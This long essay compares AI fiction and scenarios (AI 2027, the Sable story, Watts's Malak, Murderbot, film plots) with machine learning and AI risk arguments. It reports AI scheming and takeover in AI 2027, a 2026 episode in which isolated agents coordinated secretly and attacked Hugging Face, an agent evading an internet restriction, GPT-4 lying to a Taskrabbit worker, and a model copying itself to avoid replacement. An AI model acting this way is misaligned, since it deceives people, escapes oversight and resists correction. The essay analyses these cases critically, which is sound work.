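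Unreadable reasoning matters more in *AI 2027* than in the Sable story. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, no leading company used neuralese in its best models. They acknowledged that if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in mostly honest English, bad aims would be much easier to notice and the story would be more hopeful.

AI in Context's video retelling of the Sable story leaves out Sable's long-term memory and its ability to improve with extra machines. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context retelling* explains that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without these abilities.

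### What the older plots would recognise

Skynet becomes self-aware on a specific date, 29 August 1997, whereas Agent-4's aims drift over months of training, and nobody, including Agent-4, could name the day it turned against OpenBrain. Sable is closer to Skynet, because it forms a plan during its first night, in a chapter titled "Realization".

In these stories, finding the fault in a dangerous AI has changed more than shutting it down. Bowman could stop HAL by pulling out parts of one computer, while OpenBrain's models run as hundreds of thousands of copies. But Skynet was already a network in 1984, and OpenBrain does manage to switch Agent-4 off in one of the endings. Susan Calvin knew that Nestor 10 was dangerous because she knew which half of the First Law was missing. OpenBrain's staff can't look up the fault in this way and must guess at Agent-4's motives from its behaviour, which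 "AI 2027" compares to doing psychology.

This contrast fades as *AI 2027* goes on. Agent-4 has a jumble of conflicting drives, but it builds Agent-5 around one goal, making the world safe for Agent-4. It also rewrites much of the new network as readable, though very long, computer code. Agent-5, the machine that takes over, therefore has a single explicit goal, like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, and is partly an ordinary program.

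The later chapters of both stories rely on familiar plots. The AIs gain power within a few years, and by the time people could see the danger, nobody can fight back. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart secretly make a deal without their governments' knowledge, much as Colossus and Guardian do. American commanders take people out of military decisions, as in *WarGames*, but they do so because they fear China's new weapons, not because officers fail to launch. Officials come to depend on Agent-5 as Butler's Victorians depended on their engines, and "AI 2027" compares losing it to losing a laptop and a best friend at once.

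### A fable about misgeneralisation

In 2023 the writer Bard asked for a fable about training that produces the wrong aim. Yudkowsky's long dialogue "On Fleshling Safety" (2025) comes close. It imitates *The Cyberiad*, Stanisław Lem's comic tales of robot inventors. Its characters are also robots, and the untrustworthy creatures they argue about are humans.

Long ago, a robot named Trapaucius put a simple self-copying molecule on Earth to see what would evolve. On his last visit, 20,000 years ago, he saw humans with bows and arrows, and children obeying their parents. He concludes that humans are "korrigible", meaning they accept correction from whoever made them. Because he started life on Earth, he expects them to hand over most of their rare metals as soon as he asks.

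His friend Klurl replies that many other instincts would produce the same behaviour. Natural selection might have given children love, respect and a tendency to imitate, which would all lead them to obey their parents some of the time. Inside a family, an observer could hardly tell these instincts from korrigibility, but they would lead to very different behaviour when a robot arrives from space and demands iridium. Trapaucius dismisses disobedient children as faulty copies of the obedient kind, so nothing he sees can change his mind.

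The robots also seize a woman named Karissa Sivar and tell her to answer some sums correctly and others incorrectly, so that they can learn what her lies look like. She has read science fiction about mind-reading, along with reports of experiments on language models, and she deliberately tenses up whenever they order her to lie. When they ask how to make humanity obey, she tells them to leave their knowledge behind and come back later. Trapaucius takes this as a sign of good will. People start using the knowledge to build their own AI, but a hidden device burns the Earth's surface before they finish. Trapaucius had unknowingly buried the device, because something built into all robots made him do it.

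Some readers objected that nobody who trusts language models reasons as Trapaucius does. Optimists think that a model learns from human writing what following instructions involves, and that post-training can then pick out this behaviour reliably enough. They don't claim that every mind naturally obeys its maker. Developers also choose the training examples and keep checking the results, whereas Trapaucius started evolution and left. Klurl has an unfair advantage too, because his guesses about humans come from an author who knows how humans turned out.

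Yudkowsky answered that some people still hadn't understood the basic problem, which is that training examples don't determine which motives a model ends up with. His dialogue makes that point clearly, but it leaves open how often a wrong motive would survive when developers are looking for it, which is the question he and the optimists disagree on.

### Objections and replies

*AI 2027* and the Sable story both depend on one AI being well ahead of the others. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind, but by early 2026 several real companies were competing for the lead. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), published by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, responds with a new scenario in which two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain.

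Yudkowsky and Soares defend their choice of a single AI in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*. They note that human and chimpanzee brains are similar, yet only humans built a civilisation. They suspect that AI has a comparable threshold, which one system will cross first. They also mention that OpenAI produced a useful chatbot before its competitors did. This example gives them little support, because those competitors caught up, whereas Sable has to stay ahead until no other AI can catch up.

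In a 2025 review for *Asterisk* magazine, the writer Clara Collier criticised Sable's sudden rise. She argued that if AI improves gradually, people can study weaker systems and correct their mistakes before a system is strong enough to win, so the book's story needs a big jump in ability, which it should argue for. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events, when they could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. That might satisfy a reader who finds the later chapters too fast, but Collier's doubt is about the night when Sable first outgrows its makers' controls.

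Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a July 2025 response to *AI 2027* that the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences hardly improve. In the story, medicine can cure most diseases by 2029, yet an engineered infection kills almost everyone in 2030. The scenario partly answers this objection, because by then AIs with the same aims run the economy and the armed forces on both sides, and would presumably run the defences too. The plot then depends on governments having handed all of this to machines they can't check, which they do in the story because they fear a rival country.

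Other critics find the slowdown ending too lucky. Kokotajlo and his co-authors never presented it as a recommendation, and they have since described what they would prefer in a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduce the sequel, summarise the plan as a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

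### The timetable

*AI 2027* gives dates, so readers can check it against events. In one of its notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland say the scenario shows roughly the course they thought most likely, but that their median dates for human-level AI were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ because a forecaster may think 2027 more likely than any other single year and still think the event will probably come later.

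In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the calculations behind the dates. They relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, all the later ones together with it take

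4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at an hour or a second, so a curve like this produces an early date almost regardless of what today's AI can do.

The forecasters let the doublings speed up because someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require more. This supports some acceleration, but it doesn't show that each doubling should be 10% faster. In July 2025 they revised the forecast, which moved the median date for an AI that can replace the best programmers back by a year and a half. They later corrected a graph whose curve they had generated incorrectly.

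Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. For example, they had expected AI agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the middle of 2025. The leading models scored about 75% that August.

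If progress continued at 65% of the forecast pace, the superhuman programmer expected in March 2027 would arrive in the spring of 2028, about 35 months after publication instead of 23. Superintelligence would move from December 2027 to the spring of 2029. But the grades cover only the easier part of the forecast. "AI 2027" warned that its predictions would be much less certain after 2026, when the story depends on AI speeding up its own development.

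METR's measurements also suggest a later date than the story's. "AI 2027" calculates that, if the trend keeps speeding up, AIs could by March 2027 complete software tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability, and said its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, or another 28 months at four months each, though the model's real horizon may have been longer than 16 hours.

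### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Much of this resembles *AI 2027* and the Sable story, in which large numbers of agents cooperate in ways their makers never approved. But the apparent motive METR reported, finding out how the test was scored, is closer to that of Agent-3, which tries to do whatever looks good to the people grading it. It is very different from Agent-4's plan to control its own successor.

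The agents also failed to keep the attack secret. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended, and by 20 July OpenAI had found that its agents were probably responsible. Agent-4 and Sable, by contrast, avoid open conflict until they expect to win. This difference is weaker evidence against the stories than it seems, because nobody could compare them with an attack that went unnoticed.

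OpenAI's response was more cautious than OpenBrain's in the race ending. It paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, the company announced a broader pause. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

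OpenAI had an easier decision than OpenBrain's committee because it was dealing with a known attack on another company, and METR could examine the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. The committee had a leaked memo, some suspicious test results and a model whose reasoning nobody could read.

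## Published science fiction since 2010: how much machine learning is in it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors made their dangerous AI a trained network because AI companies were building trained networks. Most science fiction writers of the same period did not start from the technology companies were building, according to Jo Lindsay Walton's *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024). Walton, a University of Sussex researcher who also writes fiction, searched short stories from roughly the previous ten years, along with a few novels, for signs of machine learning, the techniques that let a program get its behaviour from data.

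He found few stories about machine learning. By then it had spread through finance, medicine and policing, but most of the stories still asked, as Čapek, Asimov and Clarke had, whether a machine could feel, fall in love or one day revolt. In a draft, Walton (2023) made the same complaint about critics, noting that *AI Narratives* (2020), a scholarly collection on the history of stories about intelligent machines, "barely mentions Machine Learning".

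Walton sorts the stories into four groups:

| Group | What machine learning does in the story | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No machine learning | Nothing, or it supplies a title | Hugh Howey's "Machine Learning" (2018): robots building a lift into space rise against their masters |
| Sentience | It explains how a machine came to have feelings | Holli Mintzer's "Tomorrow Is Waiting" (2011): a student accidentally makes a sentient Kermit the Frog for a class |
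| Rule by algorithm | It scores and steers people, usually as "the algorithm" or "the platform" | Stephen Oram's "Poisoning Prejudice" (2023): someone keeps uploading pictures of petty crime to get the area more police |
| Machine learning proper | The plot concerns training or what a model has learned | S. L. Huang's "Murder by Pixel" (2022): a journalist asks who is to blame for a chatbot that hounds people |

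A title doesn't reliably show which group a work belongs to. Nancy Kress also wrote a story called "Machine Learning" (2015), but Walton puts hers in the last group and Howey's in the first.

Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) belongs with the stories about sentience. A scientist wants to open up Klara, a robot companion, because nobody can see how her mind works. Researchers have the same problem with neural networks, but Walton points out that Klara narrates the whole book and explains herself very well. He seems to overlook a better match with machine learning, which is that Klara generalises from too few examples. She runs on sunlight and once saw a beggar appear to revive in the sun, so she concludes that the sun can cure a sick girl, and much of the plot follows from this.

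### The Chinese exceptions

Walton thinks some of the most striking exceptions come from Chinese writers. He names Xia Jia, Yang Wanqing and Mu Ming, and discusses *AI 2041* (2021), a book of ten stories by Chen Qiufan. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, follows each story with an essay on the technology.

In Chen's "The Golden Elephant", a family in Mumbai buys insurance from a company whose app adjusts the premium as their habits change. The premium rises whenever the teenage daughter gets closer to a boy at school. He comes from a low caste, and the software has learned from its data to associate people like him with higher risk, though nobody gave it any information about caste. If the insurer had used written rules, somebody would have had to include caste or a stand-in for it, and the story would be about a bigoted employee.

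Walton admires Chen's stories more than the book. He thinks Lee's cheerful essays talk readers out of the doubts that the stories raise.

### Old ideas in new stories

Walton calls recent fiction about AI "Disinformative Anticipatory-Residual Knowledge", or DARK. Twentieth-century writers anticipated thinking machines, and their ideas remain in today's fiction as a residue that misinforms readers who take it for an account of present-day AI. He compares the genre to a charming, semi-retired expert who has stopped following the field without noticing and corrects colleagues when they mention anything new. In a note, he admits that "misinformative" would be kinder than "disinformative".

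Walton's best example is Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four v. ORWELL" (2023), about publishers and a language model. ORWELL explains that its data includes the whole of every written work it was given. A real model can usually repeat only scattered passages word for word, and developers treat this as a fault. Writers are free to invent a machine that works differently, but Walton objects that many readers already believe real models work like ORWELL, so they won't notice the invention.

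Walton doesn't explain how he chose the stories or how many he read, so his essay can't show what share of the genre uses machine learning. He also leaves out Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), whose whole plot depends on training. Its characters spend years raising digital creatures that can learn only from experience, and the trouble starts when the company that made the creatures closes. An essay that began with Chiang might have given a more favourable picture of the genre.

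The writers in Walton's last group often had unusual access to the technology. Kress wrote for an anthology that Microsoft commissioned, and Ken Liu had been a software engineer. Walton also credits Chen with illuminating machine learning. Chen had worked at Google and Baidu and wrote his book with an AI specialist. Most writers know AI from other fiction, which would help explain why the old questions persist. Walton expected ChatGPT to change the situation quickly, perhaps before his essay appeared.

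### "Malak": a drone that learns to hate screaming

In Peter Watts's *Malak* (2010), engineers give an armed drone called Azrael something like a conscience. Azrael has previously ignored civilian deaths when deciding whether to strike. New software makes it predict how many civilians a strike will kill, count those deaths against the strike, and afterwards compare the prediction with the result.

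Once its predictions are good enough, Azrael can call off an attack. Its commanders sometimes overrule it when it does, but they never overrule a decision to attack. Azrael therefore learns to hesitate before sparing people but not before killing them.

The strikes that kill the most civilians also produce the most screaming. Azrael was not programmed to give screams any weight, but it comes to treat them as a sign that a mission is going wrong. One morning it firebombs a cave and hears children among the people burning. It shoots them because its software usually counts people in that state as already dead, so killing them would stop the noise without adding to the death count.

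Watts gives no figures for this, so these are invented. Suppose a strike leaves ten people wounded. A dead civilian carries a penalty of 10 points, and the screaming will add another 30 if nothing cuts it short.

| How the software counts the wounded | Cost of leaving them | Cost of shooting them |
|---|---|---|
| As dead, 10 points each | 100 + 30 = 130 | 100 |
| As wounded, 4 points each | 40 + 30 = 70 | 100 |

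Azrael shoots only in the first case. The massacre requires both a badly designed count, which is misspecification, and an aversion that Azrael learned on its own. The engineers wanted it to avoid hurting people, but it learned to avoid hearing them, which is misgeneralisation.

The ending depends much less on learning. Azrael has a written rule that anyone who attacks six or more blues becomes red. It can't tell attacking from ordering an attack, so it concludes that commanders who override its refusals are enemies, and flies home with a small nuclear bomb. A drone that had never learned anything could reach the same conclusion from that rule, and the fault is one that Powell could have diagnosed in Asimov's robot stories. Learning does help Azrael get home, because it has noticed that overrides never reach it near the ground and so flies two metres up.

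Watts shows where some of this came from by opening with a line from *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a 2008 report by Patrick Lin and colleagues, and another from the US Department of Defence on lawful civilian deaths. Nobody in the story notices the danger. Technicians test Azrael with imaginary missions, and because its answers are correct, they don't look into how it reaches them.

Walton classes "Malak" as a story about sentience. Watts insists that Azrael is "smart but not awake", yet he writes that it hesitates and that it would give almost anything for the sounds to stop. Walton is right that such language encourages readers to imagine feelings, but the plot works without them. Few stories show so precisely how a machine built with good intentions could learn the wrong lesson.

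### A story about training data

Ken Liu's *50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know* (2020) is about WHEEP-3, a neural network at Stanford. It consists of WHEEP-3's obituary, written by another machine, and a list of advice that WHEEP-3 wrote for other AIs. There are no killings in the story.

Dr Jody Reynolds Tran trains WHEEP-3 on books and papers about ethics and AI, to help teach students. It starts criticising the AI industry, and Tran publishes its remarks as a bestseller under her own name before revealing that WHEEP-3 wrote them. One complaint is that trainers ignore machines that have "taken shortcuts in the dataset divergent from the real goal". The network that ran past the coin in CoinRun had learned a shortcut of this kind.

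WHEEP-3 then produces thousands of "seeds", strings of near-nonsense such as "DINOATED CONCENTRATION CRUSCH THE DEAD GODS". It claims that new networks will become more thoughtful if developers add the seeds to their training text. Other researchers mostly can't reproduce the studies that find a benefit, but developers use the seeds anyway, and they become some of the most widely used training documents in history. Then Tran announces that she wrote nearly all of them herself, and by the time she takes this back, everyone has chosen a side.

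This plot wouldn't work if WHEEP-3 ran on written rules, because the quarrel is about what people should put into training text and whether anyone can tell what effect it has. The harm is modest. An industry has trained its machines on a text it doesn't understand, partly because of fashion and academic careers.

In an interview with Uncanny Magazine (*Ken Liu*), Liu said he couldn't write during the pandemic and built a small neural network, "robo_ken", to help. He trained it for about five days on all his own fiction and nothing else, partly to avoid copyright problems. It predicted text one letter at a time and did not treat words as units. It produced about a tenth of the finished story, mostly in the list, including "I never expected to sell my rational numbers." Liu wrote the seeds himself by exaggerating the oddities in the network's output, so what Tran claims about WHEEP-3 was true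 of robo_ken.

Liu's list of things AIs should know includes HAL 9000, the Terminator and Frankenstein, as well as "The yearnings they'll attribute to you." Gwern's model becomes dangerous by reading about a fictional AI, but Liu treats such stories as information about people.

### What the counts measure

Christopher Noessel, a designer who writes about technology in films, tried to find out which stories about AI were missing from the screen. His series of posts, Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), covers about 120 films, series and single episodes drawn from a workshop in Norway, a Wikipedia list and IMDb. For each title, he wrote down what a viewer might conclude about real AI. He then listed what researchers want done about AI, based on a handful of their public statements, and checked which items had a match on screen.

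Noessel found matches for 22 items and none for 27. Films cover aligning an AI's goals with ours and keeping it under control. They leave out AIs that explain their reasons or report how confident they are, and people who can appeal a machine's decision. He adds that a villainous AI is often bad "for no reason or a silly reason".

Noessel's matches can be generous. He lists machines that infer causes from examples, rather than following fixed rules, as a subject that films cover. A few paragraphs later, he gives it as an example of what they don't show. He says that his method isn't scientific and relies on his own interpretation.

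He also arranged the titles by date. Those from the 1940s and 1950s had helpful robots, those from the 1960s to 1980s had machines that ruled people, and those from the 1980s to about 2005 had machines that were simply evil. The number of titles didn't rise and fall with AI research, which lost much of its funding in 1974–80 and again in 1987–93. It rose sharply from 2011, a year before the deep network won the image-recognition contest. The evidence for the early periods is shaky because he has at most one title a year before 1977.

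Another count suggests that how often films make AI the villain depends little on the AI technology of the time. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used plot summaries and found that AI was villainous about half the time. That share stayed constant for seventy years, even as researchers moved from written rules to neural networks.

Larger studies mostly sort stories by what the machines mean to people. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. One pair is the hope that machines will free people from work and the fear that people will become useless. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues worked with critics and writers to score 115 fictional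 AIs on several characteristics, then used a clustering program to group them into four types: humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers and infrastructure.

*Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) examines how nine films, each with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb, present the future of AI and how it is governed. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* describes AI characters as tools, supporters, companions and sometimes equals. A robot nursemaid that learns and one that follows rules could both be companions, so these categories can't show whether machine learning has reached fiction. To find out, somebody would have to take a large sample of works and record each one's date and where its machines' aims come from.

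### Film and television up to 2026

Noessel thinks films neglect the making of AI because design is slow, repetitive work that looks wrong until just before the end. Training is even less suited to film because, as Walton describes it, a data scientist starts the program and then does something else for minutes or weeks.

The closest to an exception that Noessel found was the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–16), whose flashbacks show an inventor teaching a surveillance AI. He has to delete early versions that lie to him or try to escape, so the series depends on training more than most. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot named Ava has learned facial expressions from the cameras of the world's phones. This helps her charm the young man testing her, but she escapes because her maker has set escape as the test.

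*M3GAN*, released widely in January 2023, is about a doll that learns by watching the girl it belongs to. The girl's aunt, who built the doll, tells it to protect the girl from physical and emotional harm. It kills a neighbour's dog, then the neighbour and a school bully. Williamson's humanoids had much the same instruction in 1947, and a doll programmed by hand could take it just as literally. In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), the doll changes sides, as the Terminator did in 1991, and fights a military robot based on its design.

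The villain of the last two *Mission: Impossible* films (2023 and 2025) is the Entity, an escaped cyberweapon that takes over the world's nuclear arsenals. It misleads the hero, Ethan Hunt, by imitating a colleague's voice, a trick partly inspired by AI-generated media. But Hunt can defeat it only by recovering its original source code from a sunken submarine. A neural network's source code would reveal little about what the network has since learned, so the main plot of both films treats the Entity as an ordinary program.

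Empire listed several other 2023 films with an all-knowing AI like the Entity, and quoted the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong as saying that "all AI movies get it really, really wrong".

In *Companion* (2025), a man changes his robot girlfriend's settings so that she will kill somebody for him. The danger comes from her owner changing those settings, and training plays no part in it.

*Mercy* (2026) tells one of the stories that Noessel found missing. An AI judge gives a detective ninety minutes to lower its estimate of the chance that he murdered his wife. The judge reports its confidence as a percentage, as researchers have asked AI systems to do. But somebody has framed the detective, and the planted evidence would mislead a human judge too. A plot about training might instead have had the judge learn from years of wrongful convictions.

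Gore Verbinski's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) borrows the look of generative AI. *Mind the Glitch*, a column about the trailer, suggests that Hollywood has given up on frightening or wise machines and now presents AI as an "endlessly glitched-out nonsense engine". But the film's hero has come from the future with the same goal as the heroes of the older *Terminator 2*, to prevent a machine takeover.

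Some writers leave machine learning out deliberately. Martha Wells has said that the machines in her Murderbot books, which became a television series in 2025, aren't about language models. The first book, *All Systems Red*, came out in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Still, Wells raised a real machine learning problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction, Fact, and Our Dreams for the Future* (2020), a discussion among science fiction writers. She asked whether anyone had found a way to counter the bias that an AI might pick up from trolls on social media. Malka Older replied that people hadn't solved this for themselves yet, and that an AI would take its cues from them.

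Murderbot, the narrator of Martha Wells's The Murderbot Diaries, is a security guard, part machine and part cloned human tissue, that has disabled the device forcing it to obey. It mostly uses its freedom to watch television serials. Wells is writing about a person owned by a company, so her machine has to be a person from the start, and how engineers trained it matters little.

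## Does fiction about AI only describe its own time?

Some critics think nearly all fiction about AI resembles Martha Wells's Murderbot books in being about people. They say it describes the writer's own society and tells readers little about real or future machines. This criticism usually combines four claims:

1. Writers take their materials from their own period.
2. Their stories are therefore unreliable as forecasts.
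3. The machines really stand for something else, such as workers or corporations.
4. People who study AI risk have inherited their assumptions from fiction.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a play about exploited workers could still contain a good forecast, and a researcher could get a correct idea from a bad film.

### Materials from the period

Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969) takes place on a planet of androgynous people. In her *Introduction to The Left Hand of Darkness*, Le Guin (1976) denied that she was predicting such a people. She wrote that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive", because novelists can report only what they have seen and heard in their own time. She called the future in a novel a metaphor.

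Le Guin compared strict extrapolation to feeding mice large doses of a food additive to learn what small doses do to people. The mice nearly always get cancer, and a writer who extends one trend far enough nearly always predicts the end of human liberty or of life on Earth. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser fits this description because he gave a machine a single goal with no limit.

The Marxist critic Fredric Jameson went further in *Progress Versus Utopia; or, Can We Imagine the Future?* (1982). He noted that the streamlined cities people once imagined as the future now survive on peeling murals. He thought science fiction lets readers see their own shopping centres and power stations as the distant past of some later world. In his view, writers who try to picture a truly different society mostly show that they can't.

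Jameson found evidence for this in how the novels end. A novel has to end even though history doesn't, so writers blow up the universe or install a world government that never changes. He thought such endings showed where a writer's imagination had reached its limit. Nearly everyone dies at the end of the Sable story and in one ending of *AI 2027*, which also makes those stories easier to end.

In a conversation with e-flux (2024), Ted Chiang says that for most of history people expected their grandchildren to live as their grandparents had, and that the idea of progress became popular only with the Industrial Revolution. He also recalls Le Guin's remark that capitalism seems inescapable, as the divine right of kings once did. People's failure to imagine a change is therefore poor evidence that it won't happen.

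The claim about materials is true in a weak form. Butler wrote about steam engines because he had seen them. But many writers use materials older than their own period, as Walton complains recent fiction does. Others anticipate later technology, as Lem did with his evolving swarm of 1964. A critic could answer that Lem only combined ideas he already knew, but by that standard no story could count as evidence against the claim.

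### Whether the stories can forecast anything

Le Guin said that predicting the future was a job for prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists, not novelists. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is futurology by that division, although it tells a story. They meant it as a forecast and graded it afterwards, so they couldn't excuse a wrong date as a metaphor.

A forecast based on the knowledge of its own period can still be right, as predictions of eclipses show. H. G. Wells took the idea for his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) from the chemist Frederick Soddy's book on radium, and imagined atomic bombs that destroy cities, though he wrongly had them keep exploding for days. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year.

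A single success like this doesn't show that novelists are good at forecasting. Suppose that 200 novels each have a 1% chance of matching some later technology by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87, or 87%.

Readers remember the novel that matched later events and forget the other 199. Judging the whole genre would require listing its predictions, including the ones that now look silly, before checking them.

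A story can also be useful without predicting anything. Le Guin suggested reading science fiction as a thought experiment, in which a writer imagines that something is true and works out what happens. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to build an Outcome Pump, but readers can still check whether the disaster he describes follows from how the pump works.

Jameson checked George Orwell's *1984* in this way. Orwell gives his rulers complete technological control, but also argues that science can't advance without freedom of thought. Jameson pointed out that if science does need that freedom, the rulers should lose the technology that keeps them in power. Buterin found a similar inconsistency in *AI 2027*, between its advanced medicine and its deadly infection. Neither objection depends on when the author was writing.

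### Robots as workers, AI as a corporation

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* supports the claim that fictional machines stand for something else. His brother Josef suggested the word "robot", from *robota*, the Czech word for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. The play's robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. Domin, the factory's manager, expects them to make goods so cheap that nobody will have to work.

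Human workers riot against the robots, and governments arm the robots to put down the riots and later to fight wars. People stop having children. Helena, a visitor who wanted to free the robots and stayed to marry Domin, persuades one of the scientists to make them more like humans. The robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

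Most of this plot would still work if the robots were serfs. An exception is that Helena burns the only instructions for making robots, so the victorious robots can't produce any more of their kind. The play also gives an economic reason why nobody stopped production. As the robots surround the factory, its business manager says that demand had driven production all along and the managers had only followed it. Butler's machines came to power in much the same way.

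Čapek wrote in London's *Saturday Review* in 1923 that people had interested him more than robots in *R.U.R.* He thought Domin was right that machines free people from toil, and that Alquist was also right to fear what this would do to them.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay BuzzFeed published in December 2017, Chiang applied a similar reading to real predictions about AI. The essay begins with an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI told to pick strawberries destroys civilisation to turn the whole planet into strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI sounded like a technology company.

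The discussion page *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) quotes the central step of Chiang's argument. He writes that superintelligence is such a vague idea that it could just as well be a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems no human can follow. But when people in Silicon Valley imagine one, they come up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". He concludes that the industry's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", a line also quoted by Salon (2017).

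Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, made the same comparison that month in a talk called "Dude, You Broke the Future!" He called corporations "slow AI" and used their history to guess how AI on computers might develop. He had already used the idea in his novel *Accelerando* (2005), in which descendants of automated trading systems outcompete humans economically and drive them out of the inner solar system.

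In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Scott Alexander agreed that corporations and superintelligent machines could be alike. People at Facebook know that friends enjoy meeting in person, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He denied that this likeness makes the fear of AI absurd, just as the resemblance between fusion power stations and stars doesn't prove that engineers can't build the stations.

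Alexander also thought that anyone can find resemblances of this kind. He joked that black holes were a projection by Einstein, a superstar who helped science departments suck up money that should have gone to the arts. He added that the worry about AI didn't start with Silicon Valley's billionaires, since Bostrom was at Oxford and Yudkowsky, he thought, was living in Chicago.

Some of Alexander's readers replied that he had missed the point, because Chiang was warning about capitalism and had no need to prove AI safe. That reading makes the essay more reasonable, but it also means the essay is no longer an argument against people who worry about AI. According to Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang has also examined the assumptions behind runaway self-improvement and found them implausible. That objection does not depend on how technology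 companies behave.

The comparison with corporations may make the danger more believable. If a company can harm people while pursuing a target, even though all its employees know better, a machine with a target might do so too. But a corporation needs workers, customers and the protection of the courts, so governments have ways to restrain it. Bostrom's machine would need none of these once it had its own factories, so a corporation can't simply take its place in the story.

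### Film plots in predictions of doom

The fourth claim concerns researchers more than novelists. An article in Communications of the ACM gives a blunt version of it. In response to people who ask what intelligent machines will think of us, the article says there is no "they" and blames "endless Hollywood blockbusters" for the idea that there is.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a more careful case in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, August 2024). He argues that predictions of doom simplify events as films do. *The Imitation Game* (2014), for example, shows Alan Turing and about six colleagues breaking German codes, although thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park. Lee doesn't think calling an idea science fiction is an objection to it, since self-driving cars were science fiction a generation ago.

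| Habit of film plots | Where Lee finds it in predictions of doom | His objection |
|---|---|---|
| One moment changes everything | An AI begins to redesign itself and is superintelligent within days | Meta already used its Llama models to prepare training data for the next ones, and progress stayed gradual |
| One character has unique powers | A single AI takes over the world | Companies sell many copies, so other people would have equally good AIs to defend them |
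| Machines have personalities | AIs develop greed and ambition | Waymo's driving software forgets everything at the end of each ride |
| Nobody understands the genius | People can't follow the AI's reasons and have to obey it | Turing was good at explaining his methods, and a brilliant AI could do the same |

As part of his case against a sudden leap, Lee counted 736 contributors to Llama 3.1, compared with about 170 for Llama 2, so Meta's staff had grown even as its models did more of the work. One of his readers answered that self-improvement would take over only after machines had replaced the last few people who slow the process down. If so, a growing staff shows only that this hasn't happened yet.

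Most of Lee's case rests on reasons other than the resemblance to films, which proves nothing by itself. Some of those reasons have not held up well. He thought a science chatbot might suggest hacking into somebody's data centre, but saw no reason to give it the power to do so. OpenAI's agents had that power in the Hugging Face attack two years later. They were also many copies working together, whereas Lee had expected separate copies to limit one another's power.

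*AI 2027*, published after Lee's article, avoids several of these habits, since its AIs improve gradually and work as many copies. But the fate of the world still depends on one committee vote, the kind of turning point Lee distrusts.

### Tests that read like scenes

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay, finds drama in AI experiments themselves. The historian Yuval Noah Harari often tells how GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a worker on Taskrabbit and told him it had poor eyesight. According to the transcripts, researchers had instructed GPT-4 to hire someone, given it a false name and a credit card, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. OpenAI's published account left these prompts out.

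The essay does the same with a story told by Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation. In his story, a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. In the transcripts the essay cites, researchers had told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and had said that nothing else mattered. They then showed it an email that discussed its replacement and explained how it could copy itself.

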